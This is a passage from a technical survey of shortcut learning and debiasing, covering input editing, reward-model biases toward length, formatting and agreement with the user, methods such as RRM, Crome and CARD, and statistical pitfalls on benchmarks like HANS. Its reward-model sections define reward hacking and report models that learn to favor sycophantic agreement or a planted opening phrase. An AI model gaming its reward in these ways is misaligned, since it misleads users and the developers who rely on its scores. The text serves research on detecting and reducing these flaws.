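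Cotta and Maddison tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B on nine combinations of task and attribute. They measured the largest gap in the rate of positive predictions between any two values of the attribute, comparing only examples with the same label where the causal graph called for it. Averaging predictions over edited copies reduced the gap in 23 of 27 cases, while the best instruction to avoid bias reduced it in only 14. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on toxic comments, averaging reduced the gap between comments that mention Muslims and those that mention Christians from 0.34 to 0.06. For Llama on clinical notes, where the attribute was employment, the gap stayed at 0.20. Each estimate used 200 examples, so small differences may be noise.

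On random samples from the original datasets, the method changed F1 by no more than 0.05 on average. The largest change was 0.10, for GPT-4 Turbo on toxic comments.

In Matton and colleagues' tests on six models, Out-of-Context prompting scored 0.552 on reversed math data and 0.777 on reversed occupation data, below Select-CTTA on both. Part of the difference may come from the editing, since Out-of-Context prompting relied on the small models to rewrite the texts, while Select-CTTA used exact substitutions for math grading and Claude Opus for the biographies.

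### Limits of editing at prediction time

The user has to know the shortcut and all its values, and an editor has to change it without changing anything else. An opinion sentence is easy to replace, but gender can appear in names, pronouns and email addresses. Matton and colleagues had Claude Sonnet check each edited biography and discarded those that failed. They also excluded from the test set any paralegal biography that the editor could not write in all three versions (male, female and neutral), so the occupation results cover only texts that can be edited.

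Weaker models miss more of what they are meant to remove when they edit the input. Christian and Mazor let each of their two models send redacted prompts to a fresh copy of itself. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used this option in 30% of cases, and 78% of the redacted prompts still contained gendered pronouns.

Edits can also change too much. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o almost always corrects typos when it rewrites a text. A language model may assign a higher probability to a corrected copy than to an uncorrected one, which would distort token-probability weights. To account for such unintended changes, they rewrite the text a second time to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites.

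Harmless rewording can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1% of answers, so the changes after gender swaps are not evidence of a gender shortcut. Averaging over copies reduces some of this noise, and the strength check uses an average shift, in which random changes tend to cancel.

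In biographies of professors and nurses, the same study found that changing the subject from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, roughly the threshold of the strength check. The shift rarely changed the model's answer, so averaging would correct little.

Some shortcuts, such as word overlap in MNLI, may be impossible to edit. Word overlap is a necessary feature there, and raising the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis often changes the meaning of the hypothesis. Matton and colleagues did not test their method on MNLI or HANS.

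Each prediction also takes one run of the model per shortcut value, plus the editing, and the token-probability weights require access that many APIs do not provide. Editing only some inputs would reduce the computation. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024) averages predictions over ordinary paraphrases, which raised BERT's accuracy on data from other sources by 4.48 points on average without lowering its average accuracy on the original data. Paraphrasing only when the model was uncertain kept the gains with 58% fewer paraphrases. Editing only uncertain inputs is riskier when the shortcut is strong, because a strong shortcut can make a model confident and wrong. In the example above, a text with a true probability of 0.30 gets 0.891 if it arrives with shortcut value B, so it could be left unedited.

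## Removing shortcuts from preference data and reward models

A *reward model* scores answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one a person or another model preferred, and train on those choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the scores r of two answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt x give the probability that the first is better:

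P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

σ is the sigmoid function, as in CF-VQA, so an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% probability of being preferred. Training minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). A *pairwise* reward model instead takes both answers as input and predicts which one is preferred.

Developers can use a reward model's scores to guide reinforcement learning, or to choose the best and worst of several generated answers as training pairs for *direct preference optimization* (DPO). In *best-of-N* selection, they leave the language model unchanged and return the highest-scoring of N answers. In each case, a shortcut in the reward model affects what users see. *Reward hacking* occurs when a language model gets high scores through such flaws without giving better answers.

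### Length, format and agreement with the user

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined 700,000 preference pairs from eight public sources. The chosen answer was the longer one in about 60% of them, so a model that always picked the longer answer would be right that often.

The direction of such a link depends on the data. Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK's pattern search on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes most of the benchmark's prompts as having one preferred answer and three rejected ones, so a random answer to one of these prompts has a 25% chance of being the preferred one.

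| Subset | Pattern in the answer | Associated with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Section headers | Preferred | 2.83 |

In the Focus subset, only 18% of answers over 300 words are preferred, while the odds ratio implies that about 58% of shorter answers are. A reward model that favors long answers would therefore do badly on Focus, but over-correcting it to favor short answers would raise its score.

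Some of the patterns are not harmful shortcuts. Apologies, for example, are common in refusals, and refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. Other patterns arise from the topics that happen to be in the data, such as the names of Harry Potter's school houses, which predict preferred answers in one subset. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical test. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test a reward model on any of these patterns, so the results describe the benchmark but don't show whether reward models use the patterns.

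The listed patterns do not include agreement with the user. Agreement becomes a shortcut when users' suggestions are usually right, because answers that agree are then usually better. The math-grading models in the previous section learned to follow users' opinions for this reason.

*Loose lips sink ships* (2023), an early remedy, applied product of experts, a method already used for classifiers, to reward models with 7 billion parameters. One expert was meant to capture only length. Later methods mostly try to avoid naming the shortcut in advance.

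### RRM: borrowing answers from other prompts

Liu and colleagues separate two possible causes of a preference:

> prompt and answers → fit to the prompt → preference
>
> answers → artifacts → preference

Artifacts are features that depend on the answers alone, such as length or bold text. Both answers in an ordinary pair respond to the prompt, and if the better one always has more artifacts, the data cannot show which cause matters. RRM (robust reward model) adds pairs that separate them:

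1. For each prompt, it borrows the chosen and rejected answers from two other random prompts.
2. It pairs each of the prompt's own two answers with each of the four borrowed ones. The prompt's own answer wins all eight pairs, even if it lost its original comparison.
3. It pairs the borrowed answers with each other and labels all six pairs as ties.

Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs, and there are eight new pairs with a winner for each original pair. The longer answer wins half of these new pairs on average, because each answer wins at its own prompt as often as it loses when borrowed for another prompt. It therefore wins (0.6 + 8 × 0.5) / 9, or 51%, of all pairs with a winner.

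However, the longer answer is still preferred in 60% of the original pairs. A flexible reward model could learn to ignore length when an answer is off topic and use it when both answers fit the prompt, as they usually do in practice. Liu and colleagues' proof that the method removes the effect of artifacts does not rule this out, because it relies on independence relations built into the added pairs.

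Liu and colleagues trained a pairwise reward model from Gemma 2 9B. Of the pairs added to the training data, they kept only those that an ordinary reward model got substantially wrong. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy on hard chat questions rose from 51.54% to 65.57%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. They suggest that artifacts matter less in math and code. If so, there were few shortcuts to remove in those areas, and the method itself probably caused the roughly four-point loss.

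To test robustness, the RRM paper began a tenth of the chosen answers in the training data with "Sure, here is the response:". Best-of-N selection with the ordinary reward model then favored answers with that opening, and RRM reduced the effect.

The language model also improved. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO on pairs ranked by each reward model. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers out of 10, its score rose from 7.27 to 8.31. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model compares answers with GPT-4's, its win rate rose from 41.07% to 43.31%. The win rate adjusted for length rose much more, from 33.46% to 52.49%, as the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. The tied pairs contributed little to this gain, because the adjusted win rate was still 51.73% without them.

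### Crome: editing what makes an answer good

RRM weakens the influence of artifacts. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that also aims to strengthen the influence of real quality. In Crome, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, much as a label-changing edit would. The better version becomes the preferred answer in the pair.

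Such an edit can introduce a shortcut, because a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore attaches pairs of answers, both edited and original, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. The difference in clarity should not matter there, and neither should the difference in length. The training loss is

loss = − Σ log σ(Δ) − λ · Σ ½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The first sum covers pairs with a winner, with Δ as the winner's lead, and the second covers ties. A tied pair contributes 0.69 when its scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by two points, so training pushes tied scores together. Srivastava and colleagues set λ to 1.

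The reward models were trained from Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback, a set of ranked answers. UltraFeedback's held-out pairs are the original test set. The probing dataset is reWordBench, which changes inputs without changing their meaning, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Type of reward model | Training | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | reWordBench |
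|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Ordinary | 74.55 | 81.22 | 59.97 |
| | RRM | 75.20 | 82.54 | 64.68 |
| | Crome | 74.02 | 87.84 | 72.71 |
| Bradley–Terry | Ordinary | 74.60 | 79.14 | 61.48 |
| | RRM | 74.75 | 83.46 | 65.69 |
| | Crome | 74.00 | 85.46 | 69.81 |

Crome loses about half a point of accuracy on UltraFeedback and gains 12.7 and 8.3 points on reWordBench. RRM gains less on reWordBench but does not lose accuracy on UltraFeedback.

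Some of Crome's gain may come from training the reward model on Gemini's edits, which carry information about what makes a good answer. When the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote the edits for the pairwise model, the gain on reWordBench fell from 12.7 to 7.9 points. Srivastava and colleagues take this result as evidence for the causal method because Crome still beat RRM.

The Crome study tested best-of-N selection but did not train a language model with Crome's scores. With 32 answers per prompt from Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4 preferred the answer Crome scored highest in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's top answer in 21.9%, and judged the rest ties.

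### Recovering the factors behind an answer

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden factors generate each prompt and answer. They separate the factors that depend on a recorded shortcut, such as length, from those independent of it. A reward model given only the independent factors cannot use the shortcut.

They prove that data can identify the independent factors, up to a reversible transformation, if the shortcut affects the other factors strongly enough. Roughly, any event that involves a shortcut-dependent factor must have different probabilities under at least two values of the shortcut. The proof also assumes that the text fully determines the hidden factors.

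A second theorem covers shortcuts that nobody has recorded. It applies when several annotators' rankings depend linearly on different sets of factors, and it shows that the factors they all share can be recovered. These match the real factors only if every annotator uses all of the real ones and no shortcut influences every annotator. If all annotators favor long answers, the method counts length as part of quality.

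In practice, their method, CARD, trains an encoder and a decoder with the loss

loss = reconstruction error + β · KL + λ · HSIC(independent factors, shortcut)

The first term makes the factors retain enough information to rebuild the text. The KL term keeps their distribution close to the model's prior for each shortcut value. The last term uses HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, to penalize supposedly independent factors that still depend on the shortcut. A small network then learns a Bradley–Terry reward from those factors alone.

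Ng and colleagues tested CARD with a BERT encoder on two planted shortcuts. In the first, "Yes, you are right." mostly appeared in correct answers to users who had suggested the correct answer. In the second, positive shoe reviews mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers varied both correlations at test time and recorded the lowest accuracy.

| Reward model | Agreement with the user | Color and size |
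|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

For agreement, accuracy stayed within 0.05 of a model trained without the planted phrase, including on test data with the same link as in training. Ng and colleagues report no results on a standard reward benchmark and did not train a language model with CARD's scores.

Like Veitch and colleagues' overall independence penalty, the method discards real quality that is related to the shortcut, such as thoroughness if thorough answers are longer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also splits the representation in two. Its reward model gives preferred math answers nearly the same average reward regardless of length, which would be a mistake if the longer ones were better.

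### Replacing neuron activations with their medians

The methods above require training. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) instead correct a trained reward model at prediction time. They target five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

Using 500 RewardBench examples, they find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with each feature. They then fix those neurons at their median activations whenever the model scores an answer. If x₁ and x₂ are two answers with their prompt, m(x) is the neurons' activations and m* the medians, the comparison changes from the total effect to the *controlled direct effect*:

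> total effect: r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))
>
> controlled direct effect: r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

CF-VQA subtracts the direct effect because it captures the shortcut. Here the shortcut acts through the neurons, so the method keeps the direct effect. This works only if the neurons encode nothing but the shortcut. Correlation alone can't establish that, since a neuron that tracks length may also track thoroughness.

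The table compares the method with two length corrections on a 2-billion-parameter model (GRM) and a larger one (FsfairX). The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score for each character, while length regression estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts that estimate. RM-Bench, the probing dataset, has an Easy part, where the better answer has the more elaborate style, and a Hard part, where the worse answer does.

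| Reward model | Correction | RewardBench | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 88.96% | 86.68% | 45.68% |
| | Length penalty | 89.13% | 84.00% | 51.25% |
| | Length regression | 88.71% | 69.52% | 66.96% |
| | Neuron medians | 89.13% | 86.18% | 47.59% |
| FsfairX | None | 86.68% | 88.43% | 49.82% |
| | Length penalty | 89.67% | 82.39% | 59.55% |
| | Length regression | 90.08% | 59.64% | 80.07% |
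| | Neuron medians | 86.80% | 88.95% | 49.04% |

Neuron medians barely change accuracy on RewardBench but leave most of the shortcut in place. GRM still scores 39 points lower on Hard than on Easy, and FsfairX gets slightly worse on Hard. Length regression nearly closes GRM's gap, as a shortcut-invariant predictor would, but it over-corrects FsfairX, which then favors plain answers.

Shinoda and colleagues used each reward model to rank training pairs for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Setting neurons to their medians raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of reward model and language model, and raised the unadjusted rate in three. Less reliance on length does not explain the gains with FsfairX, which ranked the longer answer higher in 63.2% of training pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after.

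*HARVE* (2026) edits only the weights that turn the final representation into a score, removing the part that responds to known reward-hacking patterns. Across eight reward models, this improved robustness and preserved general capability.

### Which test set is the original one?

Reward models are usually tested on RewardBench, but *RewardBench* (2024) describes the benchmark's queries as partly out-of-distribution, so it is not held-out data from the training source. RewardBench 2 uses newly collected prompts, so it isn't either. Of the scores above, only those on UltraFeedback fit the definition of an original test set, and UltraFeedback's rankings came from an AI model.

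Even on held-out pairs, a reward model can agree less with annotators' rankings without making more errors about quality. Suppose that one answer is clearly better in 80 of 100 pairs, and annotators always choose it. In the other 20, the answers are equally good, and annotators choose the longer one 15 times. A reward model that judges quality correctly and breaks ties by length matches their choices on 95 pairs. One that ignores length matches about 90, though it judges quality just as well. Crome's half-point loss on UltraFeedback could come from ignoring such shortcuts or from judging quality less accurately, and we can't tell which from the rankings alone.

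A higher benchmark score also does not guarantee that a reward model will produce a better language model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. In Shinoda and colleagues' comparison, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored highest on both benchmarks but often produced weaker language models than the small corrected ones. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that scores on their harder benchmark correlate strongly with later performance.

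### When length and format are part of quality

A longer answer may be better because it explains more, and headers can make a complicated answer easier to follow. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) therefore call a feature spurious only if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other measured features are known. Length often does not meet this definition because it carries information about several kinds of quality. Preference data alone cannot fully determine whether a feature is spurious, since many reward functions explain the same rankings.

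Penalizing length can remove useful content. When Shinoda and colleagues applied a length penalty to the reward model GRM and used it to train Llama 3 8B, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.53% to 44.49%, but the unadjusted rate fell from 47.47% to 40.18%. Llama's answers became shorter than they were before this training. The unadjusted rate may have fallen because the answers lost substance, or because the AI judge also favors longer answers.

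Lamparth and colleagues found a loss of accuracy that does not depend on a judge's preferences. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning, subtracting λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

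They attribute this to *reward bias substitution*, in which training pressure moves from the penalized feature to a related one. The result also fits the view that length was partly useful, since short answers leave less room for reasoning and caveats. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish successful removal from substitution or over-correction, even if the true reward of every answer is known. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reports enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend running best-of-N selection or training with at least two language models, then measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness.

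## What a gain on a probing dataset does and does not show

A debiased model can score higher on a probing dataset because it relies less on the shortcut. The score can also rise because of a lucky training run, a general shift toward one answer, settings chosen on the test data, or a switch to another shortcut.

### Variation between training runs

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) measured the role of luck by fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

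| Test data | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% | under 0.5 points |
| HANS non-entailments, lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 points |
| HANS non-entailments, subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% | 2 points |
| HANS non-entailments, constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 4 points |
| Pairs that only swap subject and object | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 points |

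Every copy scored at least 93% on the HANS entailments for each rule. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI examples, so they were hard to tell apart on the original test set. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different solutions fit MNLI equally well and that small random differences in training determine which one BERT reaches.

These figures give a rough margin of error for HANS scores. HANS has six equally large categories (three rules, each with entailments and non-entailments), so a standard deviation of 12 points in one category alone gives the overall score a standard deviation of 2 points. With all six categories included, the overall standard deviation is about 2 points if they vary independently and about 3 if they rise and fall together. At the lower figure, a comparison between one debiased model and one ordinary model has a 95% margin of error of about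 6 points. With five runs of each, the margin is still about 2.7 points.

Some published gains are smaller than that, such as the 0.8 points that *Guide the Learner* reports for one version of product of experts. Gains of seven or eight points are too large to be due to chance if they are averaged over several runs. The drop in accuracy on the original test set is much easier to measure. All 100 MNLI scores fall within 1.2 points of each other, so a three-point drop is almost certainly real even in a single run.

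Debiasing can produce effects far larger than this noise. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained each of their models five times. Ordinary BERT averaged 6.5% on the subsequence non-entailments, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points, and a reweighting method raised this to 45.9% (standard deviation 6.9). Five runs are still few for the lexical overlap pairs, where their ordinary models averaged 38.9%, 11 points above the average of the 100 copies.

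### Favoring the rarer answer

Models trained on MNLI label most HANS pairs "entailment", and models trained on QQP label most PAWS pairs "paraphrase". Anything that makes them give the opposite label more often raises accuracy on the pairs where that label is correct and lowers it on the others. Only 31.3% of the PAWS pairs derived from QQP are paraphrases, so overall accuracy on them can rise even if the answers that change are picked at random.

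Suppose a model is right on 97% of the paraphrases and 10% of the non-paraphrases. Someone then flips a coin for each "paraphrase" answer and changes it to "not a paraphrase" if the coin lands heads:

| Predictions | Paraphrases | Non-paraphrases | Overall accuracy | Average of the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 97% | 10% | 37.2% | 53.5% |
| Half of the "paraphrase" answers changed at random | 48.5% | 55% | 53.0% | 51.8% |
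| Always "not a paraphrase" | 0% | 100% | 68.7% | 50% |

The coin raises overall accuracy by almost 16 points without adding any knowledge of word order. The average of the two class accuracies falls slightly, so it does not give the same false impression of improvement.

Changing answers at random does not help on HANS, because half of its pairs are entailments. Making the model answer "entailment" less often can still raise the score if it is already a little less confident on the non-entailments. For example, suppose it gives "entailment" a probability of 99% on entailments and 90% on non-entailments. Requiring 95% confidence before it answers "entailment" would correct every error without any new learning, but could cause many errors on MNLI.

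The way a study merges labels can have a similar effect. When McCoy and colleagues introduced HANS, they took the most probable of the three MNLI labels and then counted neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first made little difference, because their models almost always gave one label more than 50%. That may not hold for methods that lower confidence. If a model gives entailment 40%, neutral 35% and contradiction 25%, its answer is "entailment" under the first rule and "non-entailment" under the second.

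Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, describe a shift of this kind in a larger model. They asked GPT-4o whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, with or without graphs of each sentence's meaning. Adding the graphs raised accuracy on HANS from 82% to 87% but lowered it on MNLI from 91% to 75%. With the graphs, GPT-4o answered "no" 1,759 more times on HANS and 2,274 more times on MNLI. These counts and accuracies imply that about nine in ten of the additional "no" answers were right on HANS, but only about one in six on MNLI. Min and colleagues conclude that the graphs exaggerate small differences in wording, which happens to help on HANS.

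A model that has learned to favor "entailment" for pairs with high overlap should give that answer less often once it stops using the shortcut, so a shift away from "entailment" is not always a flaw. Accuracy on each class in both datasets shows whether the changed answers are correct.

### Tuning on the probing dataset

Most methods require choosing settings, such as penalty strength or the number of training steps. Settings that keep the shortcut score better on validation data from the same source as the training data. Researchers who have no separate validation set in which the shortcut fails often choose settings on the probing dataset itself, as Clark and colleagues did for learned-mixin.

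Choosing settings by their score on the probing dataset inflates that score even when the settings have no effect. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which on HANS is about 3 points. Someone who tries ten equivalent settings and keeps the best can expect an apparent gain of that size. Settings that do matter can also make comparisons unfair. Min and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for the usual three passes over the data, but note that training for more than ten passes significantly improves HANS scores in all their set-ups. A debiasing method that trains for longer than its baseline could gain for that reason alone.

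VQA-CP, the probing dataset for visual question answering, has no official validation set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* found that almost all methods used its test set to choose settings. The test set is also predictable, because answers that are common for a type of question in training are rare in the test, and the reverse. To show how easily a method can exploit this, the researchers built baselines that nobody would use in practice:

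- One ignores the image and picks answers at random, favoring those that were rare in training for that type of question.
- Another runs an ordinary model and rules out whichever answer it ranks first.
- A third resembles published debiasing methods. It pairs training questions with random images and penalizes the model for still giving the correct answer.

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Other" questions have answers that are neither yes/no nor a number. The held-out data comes from the VQA-CP training set, so it serves as the original test set. For the last column, the researchers trained each method again on VQA v2.

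| Method | VQA-CP test, all | VQA-CP test, yes/no | VQA-CP test, other | Held-out data, all | VQA v2 after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 | 64.7 | 59.9 |
| Random, favoring rare answers | 31.8 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 27.5 |
| Top answer ruled out | 40.6 | 82.4 | 22.3 | 30.9 | 31.8 |
| Random-image penalty, weight 5 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| Random-image penalty, weight 12 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 57.2 |

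The random baseline scored higher on yes/no questions than any published method in the comparison. Anyone tuning the penalty on the overall test score would choose a weight of 12 over 5. That choice gains 4.2 points on the test set but loses 5 points on held-out data and nearly 2 on the "other" questions, which are much harder to guess.

Most of the loss in accuracy also doesn't show up in the retrained models. With a weight of 12, the penalty lowers accuracy by 10.5 points on held-out data, but by only 2.7 on VQA v2. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so its answers are more evenly distributed and a method that reverses the usual answer lowers accuracy less.

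When this kind of penalty has a weight of 5, accuracy on "other" questions rises by 2 points on the test set and falls by 2.3 points on held-out data. The researchers take this as a sign of some real improvement and do not dismiss the penalty altogether.

### Switching to another shortcut

A model that stops using one shortcut may start using another that its developers have not noticed. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested this with six artificial tasks, three on lists of numbers and three on sentences. They planted two shortcuts in each task and made them independent of each other and of the real signal. The first was a particular word or number that was correlated with a label, and the second was a match between the two inputs. They debiased BERT against only the first shortcut.

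The table shows results for two of the tasks. In one, the model decides which list's first five numbers have the larger sum. In the other, it uses common sense to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Agreement is the share of predictions that match what a shortcut suggests, and 50% means the shortcut has no influence. All figures are averages over five runs.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
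|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | Agreement with targeted shortcut | 97.8% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 59.0% |
| | Agreement with other shortcut | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| | Accuracy without shortcuts | 83.0% | 80.1% | 80.8% | 76.8% |
| Pronouns | Agreement with targeted shortcut | 92.4% | 47.4% | 47.7% | 68.3% |
| | Agreement with other shortcut | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |
| | Accuracy without shortcuts | 50.2% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 49.8% |

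Reweighting and product of experts both remove the influence of the targeted shortcut, but on the pronoun task the models then follow a second shortcut every time and still can't do the task. They could still show a large gain on a probing dataset built around the targeted shortcut if the second shortcut worked there. Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the second shortcut in all six tasks, while confidence regularization did so in only three.

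In a further test, Ravichander and colleagues removed the second shortcut from the data, leaving debiased models only the real signal to learn from. On the task of comparing the first numbers of two lists, reweighting raised accuracy without the shortcut from 86.7% to 95.5%. On the pronoun task, every method stayed near 50%. They conclude that debiasing works when a model can learn the task but takes a shortcut instead, and that it cannot teach a task that is too hard for the model.

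A check with a larger model, DeBERTa-large, led to the same conclusions, but these datasets are artificial and contain at most two shortcuts. Real datasets contain many, and a general weak model can target several at once. Utama and colleagues found that confidence regularization with such a weak model improved accuracy on four other inference datasets. This is evidence that the model did not simply switch from one shortcut to another, unless those datasets share the new shortcut with MNLI.

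### Reading the shortcut from internal representations

Mendelson and Belinkov looked inside debiased models. They trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to tell from BERT's representation of a sentence pair whether the pair had a certain feature, such as a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise. Half of the pairs had the feature. They measured how easily the probe could learn this with

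compression = bits needed to encode the answers by guessing / bits needed with the probe's help

A compression of 4 means that the probe cuts the bits needed to encode the answers to a quarter, and at a compression of 1 it saves none. The measure reflects how easily the probe learns as well as its final accuracy, because the probe encodes the answers in stages as it learns.

| BERT's training on MNLI | Compression for word overlap | HANS non-entailments, lexical overlap |
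|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts with TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Reweighting with TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% |

In one study, every debiasing method tried on MNLI made overlap easier to read from the representation. The study's reweighting method uses the weight (1 − b)^γ, which equals Clark and colleagues' weight when γ is 1. Overlap became easier to read as γ rose from 1 to 4, which discounts shortcut examples more heavily.

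Across methods, higher compression went with better probing scores in six of seven combinations of dataset and feature. But each correlation covers only six to eight models, so even the highest (0.757) could be due to chance. Confidence regularization on SNLI was an exception to this pattern, since it lowered compression from 4.6 to 4.2 and still improved the HANS score.

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that unbiased predictions don't imply unbiased representations, but they add that this is not necessarily bad. Joshi and colleagues' account of necessary features supports this view. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a probe detects information in a representation whether or not the model uses it. Mendelson and Belinkov's finding therefore does not undermine the gains on HANS. It matters more if someone reuses the representation for another task, because a new classifier trained on it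 could pick up the shortcut again.

### How larger models do on shortcut tests

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested several larger models by asking them the questions directly, without fine-tuning. For the added-negation test, they appended an irrelevant true statement, such as "and green is not red", to the hypotheses of the MNLI sample. Each HANS cell below gives accuracy on entailments, then on non-entailments.

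| Test, no examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini-Pro | Llama 2 Chat 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI sample | 85.6% | 76.2% | 54.3% | 49.4% |
| MNLI sample with added negation | 54.3% | 53.1% | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 96.7 / 100% | 81.3 / 97.7% | 99.0 / 42.2% | 53.9 / 96.2% |
| HANS, subsequence | 95.8 / 73.5% | 88.6 / 48.6% | 99.7 / 6.0% | 57.9 / 73.9% |
| HANS, constituent | 96.7 / 80.0% | 77.9 / 47.2% | 95.9 / 0.8% | 48.8 / 75.9% |

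GPT-4 labeled nearly all the lexical overlap pairs correctly, but an irrelevant negation still lowered its accuracy by 31 points. Mistral tended to answer "non-entailment", which partly explains its high scores on that class. Scores also depend on the prompt. With three examples in the prompt, Llama 2 Chat 70B's accuracy on lexical overlap non-entailments fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, while its accuracy on the entailments rose from 66.9% to 100%. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score with the added negation to 58.3%, and adding worked examples raised it to 67.3%.

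GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS in Min and colleagues' study, which is above the crowd workers' average of 76%. The frontier models of 2026 probably score higher. HANS is therefore becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models, and their remaining errors may come from disputed or confusing pairs as well as from shortcuts.

HANS scores still distinguish weaker models from one another. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested pretrained Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction tuning. Larger models clearly outperformed smaller ones on HANS when the prompt included at least one example. For two models they trained themselves, they found almost no HANS text in the training data and no sign that leaked test examples had raised the scores.

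A HANS average near 50% can be hard to interpret, because a model that always answers "entailment" scores 50%, and so does one that guesses. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on only 32 SNLI examples, and they scored between 49.9% and 57.1% on HANS. Several of these models also did poorly on SNLI itself, so they may not have learned the task well enough to show whether they use a shortcut.

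For strong models, the score on the original test set is also harder to interpret. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI examples that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. In a subset with 100 human labels per example, replacing the official label with the majority label raised the model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.7%. If debiasing lowers such a model's MNLI accuracy by a point, the model may only have stopped predicting some disputed labels.

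Word overlap remains a problem in newer data and models. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule that guesses the label from word overlap alone had an F1 of 56.95 before filtering and 39.66 on the hard part of the final dataset. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that high overlap may explain large models' strong inference scores on metaphors. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* that overlap affects representations at every depth of the models they studied, but this alone does not show that it changes the models' answers.

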